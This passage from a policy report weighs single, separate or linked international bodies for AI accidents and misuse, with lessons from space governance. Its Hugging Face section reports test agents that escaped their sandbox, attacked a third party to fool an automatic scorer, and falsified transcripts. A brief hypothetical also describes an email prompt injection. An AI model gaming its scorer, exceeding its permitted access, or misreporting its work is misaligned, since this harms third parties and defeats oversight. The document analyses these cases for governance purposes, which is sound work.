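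### 5. Feasibility

States routinely exempt national security from their civilian AI rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across its sample. An international body with authority over both civilian and military AI would be asking governments to accept international oversight of systems they have exempted from their own rules. Some would stay out, and others would join only if they got the same exemption.

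Trager and colleagues argue that civilian and military AI "should have separate governance processes", and they give three reasons to start with the civilian side. First, companies were doing the most advanced development. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, some civilian regulation already looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay rules that states might accept now.

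A proposed International AI Organization would certify whether each country's regulation meets minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. National regulators would normally deal with AI companies directly, which should reassure governments that don't want foreign inspectors in their leading laboratories.

Trager and colleagues call for parallel work on regulating military AI, and they expect monitoring methods developed for companies to be useful there later. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude military and intelligence systems because they expect these to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

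The proposed division is by user. The civilian organisation would still deal with phishing campaigns and with criminals who use AI to design biological agents, so the argument supports something like the UN's two tracks but offers little reason to separate accidents from misuse.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a similar division for a different reason. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and it is unclear how this applies to a data centre or a model that both civilians and soldiers use. The paper therefore calls on research institutions to separate civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding.

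### What would have to be true

1. **Insulation** works only if states can settle useful technical questions without settling disputes about weapons. They must also be unable, or unwilling, to block the safety talks in order to gain something in the security talks.
2. **Expertise** favours separate bodies if specialists lose more by sharing an institution than they gain from seeing each other's cases. Someone must also be able to tell early on which specialists a case needs.
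3. **Openness** depends on whether reporters believe the barrier will hold, even when a report contains something an intelligence agency badly wants. It must also be true that rules inside a single institution couldn't earn the same trust.
4. **Participation** requires at least one important state or company that would join a safety body but not a joint one. If the same governments would refuse both, or accept both, separation gains no members.
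5. **Feasibility** requires that states would accept civilian rules but reject a joint mandate. The civilian rules must also prevent enough harm to be worth having while armies remain outside them.

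## The case for joint or linked institutions

Critics of separate institutions propose that a single institution could deal with both accidents and misuse, or that governments could keep separate bodies but link them. The most detailed proposals are for a single institution, and they cover only "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

### One inspector for both risks

Accidents and misuse often involve the same model. Suppose a company trains a model that can help design a dangerous virus and also tends to deceive its testers. The ability to help design a virus is a misuse risk and the deception is an accident risk, but investigating either requires access to the model from its developer. Two agencies would each have to negotiate that access and hire people able to use it.

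Many precautions reduce the risk of both accidents and misuse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including risk assessments before a company trains or releases a model, monitoring after release, and training methods that make a model more reliable and restrict its dangerous capabilities.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count without knowing what anyone plans to do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on frontier AI, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Their own framework requires monitoring of any site with enough computing power to break the agreement, regardless of intent.

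Governments and companies may not want an inspector who sees everything, though. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that AI inspectors could look only at randomly chosen chips, to check that nobody has tampered with remote monitoring. These checks might expose an undeclared training run, but they wouldn't reveal whether the resulting model deceives people or could help someone make a virus. The agency would still have to test the models themselves, which contain the most sensitive information.

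### Bargains across issues

Issue linkage means giving something up on one subject in exchange for a gain on another. The usual example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

One government might make advanced chips and fear AI-designed viruses, while another has few chips and mostly wants more. An institution that dealt only with misuse could ask the second government to police its developers but would have little to offer in return. One that also dealt with access to chips and models could trade that access for this policing in a single agreement. Ho and colleagues suggest, as a more speculative idea, that states could get access to shared frontier systems in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

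Linking the two issues also lets a state refuse to agree on incident reports until it gets what it wants on weapons, which separate agendas should prevent. Linkage is most useful when each side cares most about a different part of the deal. It helps much less when two rivals both want military superiority, because neither can offer the other anything it values more.

### Relabelling

A government caught attacking another country's power grid with AI agents could claim that the agents had exceeded their instructions. If separate institutions handled accidents and misuse, the case might then go to a safety body that had promised confidentiality and no punishment. A joint institution could examine the agents' logs without first deciding whether anyone intended the attack. Some critics go further and argue that nobody can reliably distinguish accidents from misuse.

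A joint institution doesn't remove the incentive to lie about intent. If it punishes only deliberate harm, it must still eventually decide whether the harm was deliberate. If it exempts armed forces, a government can keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it a defence facility.

### Lessons from trade and the environment

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the best-known analysis of centralisation in AI governance, addresses a broader question than whether to govern accidents and misuse separately. It compares putting AI policy under one global institution with leaving it to many. Its main examples are trade, which falls largely under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the environment, where hundreds of treaties overlap.

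One argument for a central institution is that it would have more political power. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties, and the conflict lasted for decades until states amended the protocol. The WTO, by contrast, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Separate AI institutions could conflict as the ozone and climate treaties did. A safety body might tell developers to publish a model's weaknesses while a security body told them to keep them secret.

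A central institution would also be cheaper to run and to take part in. Each additional forum requires travel, reports and staff, which poorer states and campaign groups struggle to afford. Separate organisations each have to find their own machine learning experts, who are scarce.

But central institutions tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have a much larger stake in the technology than the rest, and companies know more about it than governments do.

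Another worry is that a central institution would be brittle. It might fail to adapt to new problems, and lobbyists would have only one body to influence. If it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better plans. If it survived but achieved little, its existence could block those plans. Having many institutions doesn't solve the lobbying problem, however, since powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every meeting. Regular renegotiation or expiry dates for its rules might make a central body less brittle.

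Another doubt about a central AI institution is that an agreement can have many members (breadth) or strict rules (depth), but rarely both. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. A central AI institution would probably face the same choice.

The two remaining criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either side. A central institution may deter forum shopping, but moving to another forum can also break a deadlock, as it did when states banned landmines. A central institution may also coordinate policy better, though separate organisations sometimes coordinate by themselves.

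Cihon and colleagues would monitor whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps before any move to centralise, because a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their most serious doubt is whether institutional structure is the problem at all, since states that lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have opposed limits on both, and a new institution might not change their position.

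The proposed central institution could cover a few closely connected issues rather than all of AI. One version would deal with cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and future systems that match human abilities, so a single institution would handle accidents, misuse and military AI. Later, more detailed proposals are more cautious about military AI.

### Proposals for an international agency

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in 2023:

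- a Commission on Frontier AI, to assess the evidence for governments as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give more countries access to advanced systems;
- an AI Safety Project, to give leading researchers the models and computing power they need.

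"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023) proposes dividing the work by function. Its standards organisation and research project would each deal with both accidents and misuse. The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of the work the paper proposed for a Commission on Frontier AI, though only for civilian AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, helped write the paper.

They discuss military AI only briefly. They call arms control a "more distant case" because states would fear that rivals were secretly cheating and that inspectors would learn state secrets. The four institutions are meant mainly for systems that companies build, apart from the idea of offering access in return for military limits.

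Belfield's more specific plan centres on an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would set standards for frontier models, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from the technology. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization would certify countries.

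A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to comply, because its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years at most, so a government that stockpiled them couldn't avoid the rules for long. Many steps in the chip supply chain also depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers.

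The plan covers both accidents and misuse, but it drops the IAEA's restriction on military use. Under the IAEA's statute, the agency's assistance must not "further any military purpose". Belfield's agency would instead ensure that frontier AI is not "developed or deployed in an unsafe or insecure manner", so an army could use a model that met the standards. The United States might not join without this change, but it means the plan extends the civilian track to more kinds of harm without joining it to arms control.

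Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China. It would then have no access to the main rival's data centres, which would weaken one of the main arguments for a single inspector. He answers critics who say governments don't agree on the risks of AI by arguing that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. Others object that software is too intangible to inspect, and he replies that training it requires huge, visible data centres.

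In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes an institution with functions like the IAEA's to help govern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He lists five threats, including hidden large-scale use and help with cyber or biological attacks, but not military AI. All five are deliberate, so the proposed institution is closer to a security body than to a joint one.

Political leaders have been less specific. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

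The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an earlier plan with many Chinese contributors, also treats fragmentation as the problem. It proposes a UN-centred system that would deal with both technical failures and malicious use.

### Linked bodies and the regime complex

International relations scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions on the same subject, none of which has authority over the others. Cihon and colleagues' definition requires at least three institutions, with some shared members and rules that may interfere with one another. AI already has something like this in the UN's Panel and Dialogue, the CCW talks and the REAIM summits.

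Defenders of regime complexes think these arrangements adapt better than a single institution would. A few like-minded states can try a rule without waiting for everyone else, and others can copy it if it works. If one forum deadlocks, the rest can continue. In climate policy, organisations with other main purposes have tried to cut emissions within their own fields, often because the UN climate conference asked them to. Separate institutions can also merge when their members see a reason to, as many trade agreements did to form the WTO.

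The WTO took decades to emerge, however, and for much of that time states picked whichever forum suited them or did nothing. Governments may not have that long with AI. Linked bodies are meant to bring about cooperation sooner by making some of it compulsory.

Suppose the developer in the aviation comparison reports its escaped agent, and the software flaw the agent used, to a safety body. Technical staff shared by the safety and security bodies examine the logs once, so the two bodies don't reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If the staff find that someone directed the agent, the safety body has to refer the case. If not, the security body gets a warning about the flaw that doesn't name the developer. Joint meetings would deal with broader questions, such as whether both bodies should change their testing rules.

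Gomes suggests a referral duty modelled on the IAEA board's power to report a state to the Security Council. For AI, the difficulty is setting a threshold for referral that developers can understand before they report. Developers will report less if any suspicion of misuse triggers a referral, but the security body will learn of misuse too late if referral requires proof.

Specialists would also keep methods suited to their own subject. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that limits on computing power may be more workable for military systems than for general-purpose models, where such limits raise objections about privacy, innovation and economic power. The paper also offers an untested hypothesis that computing power tracks danger more closely in military AI. If so, military inspectors might rely on measures that would make little sense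 for civilian inspectors.

### When each version could succeed

A single institution depends on the leading AI powers seeing more benefit than danger in joining. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One of the 43 studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. If that is right, the United States and China would join a single AI institution only if they feared the spread of dangerous AI, or losing control of it, at least as much as they feared each other's lead. China could see an agency made up of US allies and backed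 by chip controls as a similar attempt to preserve American dominance.

Inspectors also need to find the chips and data centres they are meant to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones, but hidden sites become much harder to detect as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. People planning deliberate harm have the strongest reason to hide, so a joint agency might do better on accidents than on misuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that international proposals rely on tools that aren't ready for this use, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

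A joint institution would also need a way to stop disputes over weapons from blocking its safety work. For example, members could let the safety department act without a unanimous vote, though this would bring back some of the separation the institution was meant to end.

Linked bodies would require less of governments at the start than a joint institution, but they would depend more on day-to-day cooperation. Both bodies, and the companies that report to them, would have to trust the shared staff with sensitive evidence. Someone outside the body handling a case should be able to start its referral to the other body, because the first may want to keep the case to protect its sources or jurisdiction. The links would also have to be much stronger than the joint panel discussions on space held by the UN General Assembly's First and Fourth Committees, which don't oblige either committee to act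 on what it hears.

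## Can AI harms be sorted into accidents and misuse?

Governments that set up separate bodies for accidents and misuse need a way to decide which body takes a case. If officials can't tell whether a harm was an accident or misuse, both bodies may act, or neither may. Several researchers think these categories fit AI poorly, though for different reasons.

### Causes further back

The best-known objection to the distinction comes from the same 2019 essay in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe set it out. They argue that looking for an accident or for misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it, while the most important causes may lie much further back, in the pressures on everyone involved. They call the risk from such pressures structural risk.

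One of their examples is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

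Nobody wanted the crash, so it is still an accident in the sense used here, and a competent safety body would have asked who switched off the brake. The nuclear example is harder. If AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a nuclear power that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Neither a safety body nor a security body would have an AI incident to investigate. A single body that dealt only with AI incidents would miss this danger too, so the example is a reason to widen the bodies' mandates rather than merge the bodies.

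### Who gets the blame

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to both terms in a 2023 forum post about existential risk ("x-risk"), *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He expects most of this risk to come from developers who are careless about dangers they should have known about. He thinks calling the result an accident excuses them, and calling it misuse wrongly suggests that they wanted it.

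Several people replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. One pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant, assigned plenty of blame. Another suggested asking only whether the developers intended what their AI did. By that test, a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI has caused an accident, because he didn't intend what it did.

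The word "intend" was also ambiguous in the discussion. It can mean wanting an outcome or knowing that it is likely to follow, and one commenter insisted that a known side effect is not an accident. The definition used here requires wanting the outcome, so a developer who knowingly runs a risk and is unlucky has still caused an accident.

That choice is harmless as long as "accidents" can still be punished. But a safety body modelled on the aviation reporting scheme would offer leniency, and the reckless developers Krueger describes would benefit. The body could copy the aviation rule that spares only inadvertent violations, but someone would then have to find out what the developer knew, and developers who expect that inquiry may report less.

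### When the AI system is an agent

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would drop the distinction. He contrasts misuse with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that people didn't give it. The two are easy to tell apart when AI is a tool. But a criminal can tell an AI agent to go and do something, and from then on it may behave much like an agent that has gone wrong on its own, with only "the very first bit" being different.

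He thinks the technical work overlaps as well. Companies use many of the same tools to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment. Looking for a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a model to change its behaviour, is similar to checking whether a model will stop behaving well when circumstances change.

Ngo proposes looking instead for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He says it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, but he thinks the kind of group does matter. Releasing powerful models openly looks reckless if the main danger is terrorists building biological weapons, but it might help the defenders if the main danger is a state weapons programme, which will have such models anyway.

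In this short talk, Ngo offers the parallels as analogies rather than test results. They are convincing for detection but less so for the response that follows, since the police can arrest a criminal, while a misaligned model needs to be retrained or shut down.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) see much of the same overlap but want to keep both concepts. Like Lin and colleagues, they use "security" to mean protecting a system from attack and "safety" to mean preventing the system from harming the world around it. One event can involve both, as when an attacker takes over a system (a security failure) and the system then injures someone (a safety failure).

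Intent can be unclear too. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and they cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce abusive messages as a joke has attacked it, but may not have wanted to hurt anybody.

They worry mainly that a mandate for "safety" may leave out security by default. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation in 2022 made this a requirement. That is a good reason to name both safety and security in any mandate, but it doesn't settle whether one body or two should have the job.

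### How courts deal with mixed cases

But courts sort mixed cases every day. When a driver kills a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver aimed at the victim, knowingly took a serious risk (recklessness), failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or did nothing wrong. Depending on the answer, the driver may be guilty of murder or a lesser crime, liable for damages, or not liable. Criminal law makes even finer distinctions. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, according to a Just Security discussion of generative AI, while some rules on copyright and export controls require an intention to break the law.

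The reply shows that an event can be hard but still possible to classify. But courts judge people rather than events, and several people may have contributed to the same harm with different states of mind. For example, a thief may have intended the harm, while the company whose software he exploited was only negligent.

Courts also rule on intent late, after an investigation. The same police officers attend a road death whatever the driver intended, so nobody has to classify it before they set out. Separate bodies for AI accidents and misuse would have to divide cases much earlier, with much less evidence.

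### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much evidence it can take to classify a harm as an accident or misuse. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could attack software. It had deliberately turned off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Each agent had a target and one permitted way to attack it. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked in the permitted way.

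METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. About 700, trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never put in place, went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently in search of clues about how the scorer worked.

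No person ordered the attack, but it was organised like a deliberate one. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others talked agents that had little time left into running experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. If 700 people had left a record like this, a prosecutor would have had little trouble proving intent.

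The attack still counts as an accident, but Hugging Face couldn't have known that while it was happening. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI said publicly five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A security body that took the case at the start would have had good reason to suspect criminals or a foreign government.

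Even the agents' motive is in some dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded they wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The METR account is more detailed, but the investigators had only six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

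#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

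The conduct California describes is closer to recklessness than to intent, and the state doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Its legal claims, however, are for unfair competition and public nuisance (interfering with rights that a whole community shares). It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to make each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing pay $2,500 per violation.

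OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is close to a structural explanation. If every lab has the problem, punishing one may not remove it, but OpenAI's own precautions could still be inadequate.

The attack can therefore be both an accident and, if California is right, unlawful conduct by OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues investigated with the company's cooperation, and they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. The California Attorney General used subpoenas, and complains that OpenAI answered them with little more than public information and redacted messages. This difference supports keeping investigators separate from enforcers, as in aviation, but both inquiries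 were into the same accident, so neither would have been the work of a body for misuse.

Criminal law fits the case less well. The main US computer crime statute covers people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI agent does it, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's law, which dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly. Without such an offence, criminal courts cannot judge how careless a developer was.

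### Four shorter cases

Under the definitions used here, a harm is misuse if anyone used or manipulated an AI system in order to cause it. Otherwise it is an accident, however careless or reckless people were. The following cases are hypothetical.

If a driverless car enters a closed road and injures a worker, the harm is an accident, even if managers had put off a repair they knew the car needed. But it is misuse if someone moved the barriers to lure the car in. The car's records might look the same in both cases, so a safety body could spend weeks looking for a software fault before checking the barriers.

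A criminal who uses a model to break into a company and steal customer records is misusing it, even if the model works exactly as designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations. But suppose the criminal uses an agent that exceeds its instructions and shuts down a hospital's computers, which the criminal didn't want. The same intrusion then involves both misuse, in the theft, and an accident, in the shutdown.

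**An outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions.** An office worker asks an agent to summarise her email. One message contains instructions she can't see, and the agent follows them, sending her files to a stranger. The stranger wanted the files, so this is misuse under the rule. But the agent also acted against the intentions of its user and its developer, which is usually a sign of an accident.

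The rule settles this in theory, but engineers have to fix the agent whether or not the police find the stranger. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a developer liable if it had no safeguards and its model failed, but might not if it had followed best practice and an attacker got past its defences.

**A military system strikes the wrong target.** An autonomous weapon destroys a civilian vehicle after misidentifying it as an enemy truck. The commander meant to destroy a truck, so the attack was deliberate, but killing these people was an accident. The commander may also have known that the weapon made such mistakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. An army in that position would be accepting a known rate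 of error to keep up with its adversaries.

The rule classifies an event as both an accident and misuse when it involves one person's deliberate act and a result that somebody else did not want. Sorting each harm separately, instead of the whole event, removes some of the contradiction, but two separate bodies would then often work on the same case and ask for the same logs.

### How existing schemes classify risk

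The main published schemes don't agree on what they are sorting, and none has one obvious place for the Hugging Face attack.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the Hugging Face attack fits |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mostly cause | Loss of control is a malfunction, but cyberattacks come under malicious use |
| World Internet Conference | A mixture of cause, subject and severity | Critical systems, or loss of control under catastrophic risks |
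| Qi and colleagues | What needs protecting | A safety failure for OpenAI, a security failure for Hugging Face |
| US state reporting laws | Harm done, or deception of the developer | Possibly nowhere |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared five months before the cyberattack, which resulted from a loss of control. The report's category of systemic risks covers only jobs and human autonomy, so it has no obvious place for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear crisis either.

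The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published after the attack, sorts AI risks into five categories. These overlap because "misuse and criminal risks" describes a cause, while "catastrophic and existential risks" describes how bad the result might be. The catastrophic category includes both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which makes misuse easier. The paper's definition of an AI incident is more practical because it covers harm from the "development, use or failure" of a system, so people can record an incident without first establishing intent.

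A scientific review can easily put a case under two headings, but a legal duty to report requires clearer categories. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

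Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the Hugging Face attack arguably met none of these definitions. One difficulty was that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the transcript. The tests were small, and the agents stated that they tampered with records to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Lawyers could still argue over whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

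A developer might thus need to investigate an incident to find out whether it had to report it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are likely to change what governments know about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology, and safeguard failures. A company could usually apply that test within days, without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

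### Before and after the harm

Harms are hardest to sort before they happen. A developer that tests whether a model can break into computers learns about the risks of both accidents and misuse, because the same skill is useful to a criminal and to an AI agent that has escaped control. National AI institutes already test for both. However, checking customers' identities helps mainly against misuse, and removing impossible tasks from a test helps mainly against accidents. Even so, two separate testing bodies would duplicate much of each other's work.

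Sorting harms into accidents and misuse is also hard in the first days after a harm. Hugging Face had to shut the intruders out regardless of who had sent them. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs caused it, could take weeks or months. Someone has to act before it finishes, so if two institutions share responsibility, they need to agree beforehand which one will do so.

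Investigators can sort harms into accidents and misuse more reliably once they have the logs and can question the people involved. This usually happens soon enough for a court to decide who should pay damages or go to prison, although the law on AI agents still has gaps. Investigators may never be able to classify a military strike if the army keeps the evidence secret. Intent is therefore a workable basis for deciding on punishment, but a poor one for deciding who tests models or who responds first. Separate bodies could still work if they had a duty to refer cases to each other and either could open a case before knowing whether it was an accident or misuse.

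## Did a separate safety body get more done in space?

If the insulation argument is right, COPUOS members should have been able to agree on technical rules while they disagreed about weapons, because they left weapons to the CD. To some extent they have. Since the CD took up space weapons in 1982, COPUOS has adopted voluntary guidelines on debris and on the long-term sustainability of space activities. But its members wrote their most important rules before then, and in 2026 they couldn't agree on a report of their own annual meeting.

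### Treaties before the division

COPUOS members negotiated all five UN space treaties in the committee's first two decades. About twenty years of resolutions followed, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS*.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and, as Erickson and Azcárate Ortega note, prohibits military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Early space law was largely about managing nuclear danger, according to UNIDIR's *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025). One committee therefore handled peaceful use and arms control together and produced a binding treaty in the middle of the Cold War, which is the best evidence in the space record against the insulation argument.

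The Outer Space Treaty may be hard to repeat. COPUOS had only 28 members at the time, and they could build on a declaration of principles that the General Assembly had adopted in 1963. The superpowers also gave up little by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, since such weapons could make a crisis more dangerous without offering much military advantage. Anti-satellite missiles, which several states have since tested, are more useful to them.

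### The debris guidelines of 2007

Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so a loose bolt can wreck a working satellite. Engineers had largely agreed on how to deal with debris before diplomats began negotiating. In 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies set up the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), and China's agency joined soon afterwards. The IADC published its own guidelines in 2002, and its work became the basis for the COPUOS text, according to the United Nations report on the 2019 COPUOS session.

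The scientific and technical subcommittee agreed on that text in February 2007, a month after China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The full committee endorsed it in June and the General Assembly in December. The subcommittee reached agreement even though a dispute over weapons could easily have stopped the talks, but the new debris may also have made agreement seem more urgent.

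The seven guidelines ask states and operators to:

- release as little debris as possible in normal operations;
- design spacecraft and rockets so that they are unlikely to break up during a mission;
- reduce the chance of accidental collisions;
- avoid deliberately destroying objects in orbit if this would create long-lived debris;
- prevent later explosions by using up leftover fuel and discharging batteries;
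- limit how long dead satellites and rocket stages stay in low orbit;
- keep them from lingering near geostationary orbit, the high orbit that many communications satellites use.

The guideline on deliberate destruction applies to weapons tests, although it doesn't mention them. It is a weak restriction, because a state that finds destruction necessary is asked only to do it low enough for the fragments to fall back quickly. Even so, the committee for peaceful uses was able to address a military activity by treating it as a source of debris.

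COPUOS also made the text less precise than the IADC's version. The IADC recommends that a dead satellite leave low orbit within 25 years, but the COPUOS guidelines give no figure. By 2019 the IADC had added a requirement that disposal have a 90 per cent chance of success.

No state has to follow the COPUOS guidelines, but some use them as a reference for their national rules. A company that needs a licence from one of those states may in practice have to follow them. This is probably the main way the guidelines affect what operators do.

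States agreed on the guidelines but not on who should bear the cost. According to the United Nations report, some delegations in 2019 worried that measures against debris would hold back developing countries, and some wanted each state's share of the clean-up to reflect its activity in space. One delegation called for binding rules on responsibility for collisions. Others worried that no international regulation covered the active removal of debris.

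### The sustainability guidelines of 2019

The second negotiation was much slower. The subcommittee set up a working group on long-term sustainability in 2010. The group's subject ranged from national licensing laws to space weather, and it had no ready-made text from the space agencies. Members agreed on 12 guidelines in 2016 and nine more by early 2018, and formally adopted all 21 in June 2019.

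About half of the guidelines concern the safety of operations. Under one, states should share contact details for satellite operators and information about objects in orbit. Under another, satellites should be checked throughout their controlled flight for dangerously close approaches to other objects. The other half of the guidelines deal with national regulation, international cooperation and research. All of them are voluntary, like the debris guidelines, and the committee encouraged states to apply them "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

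Several other drafts failed to win consensus. Some came close to the subject of the Geneva talks, including one on unauthorised access to the hardware and software of foreign satellites and another on safely destroying objects in orbit in extreme cases. Leaving these out let members adopt the other 21. This fits Cesari's account of how the separation helped, since a delegation that disliked a security proposal could argue that it belonged elsewhere instead of fighting over its merits.

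Those drafts probably took up negotiating time, but they can't explain the whole delay, because the first 12 guidelines contained little about security and still took six years.

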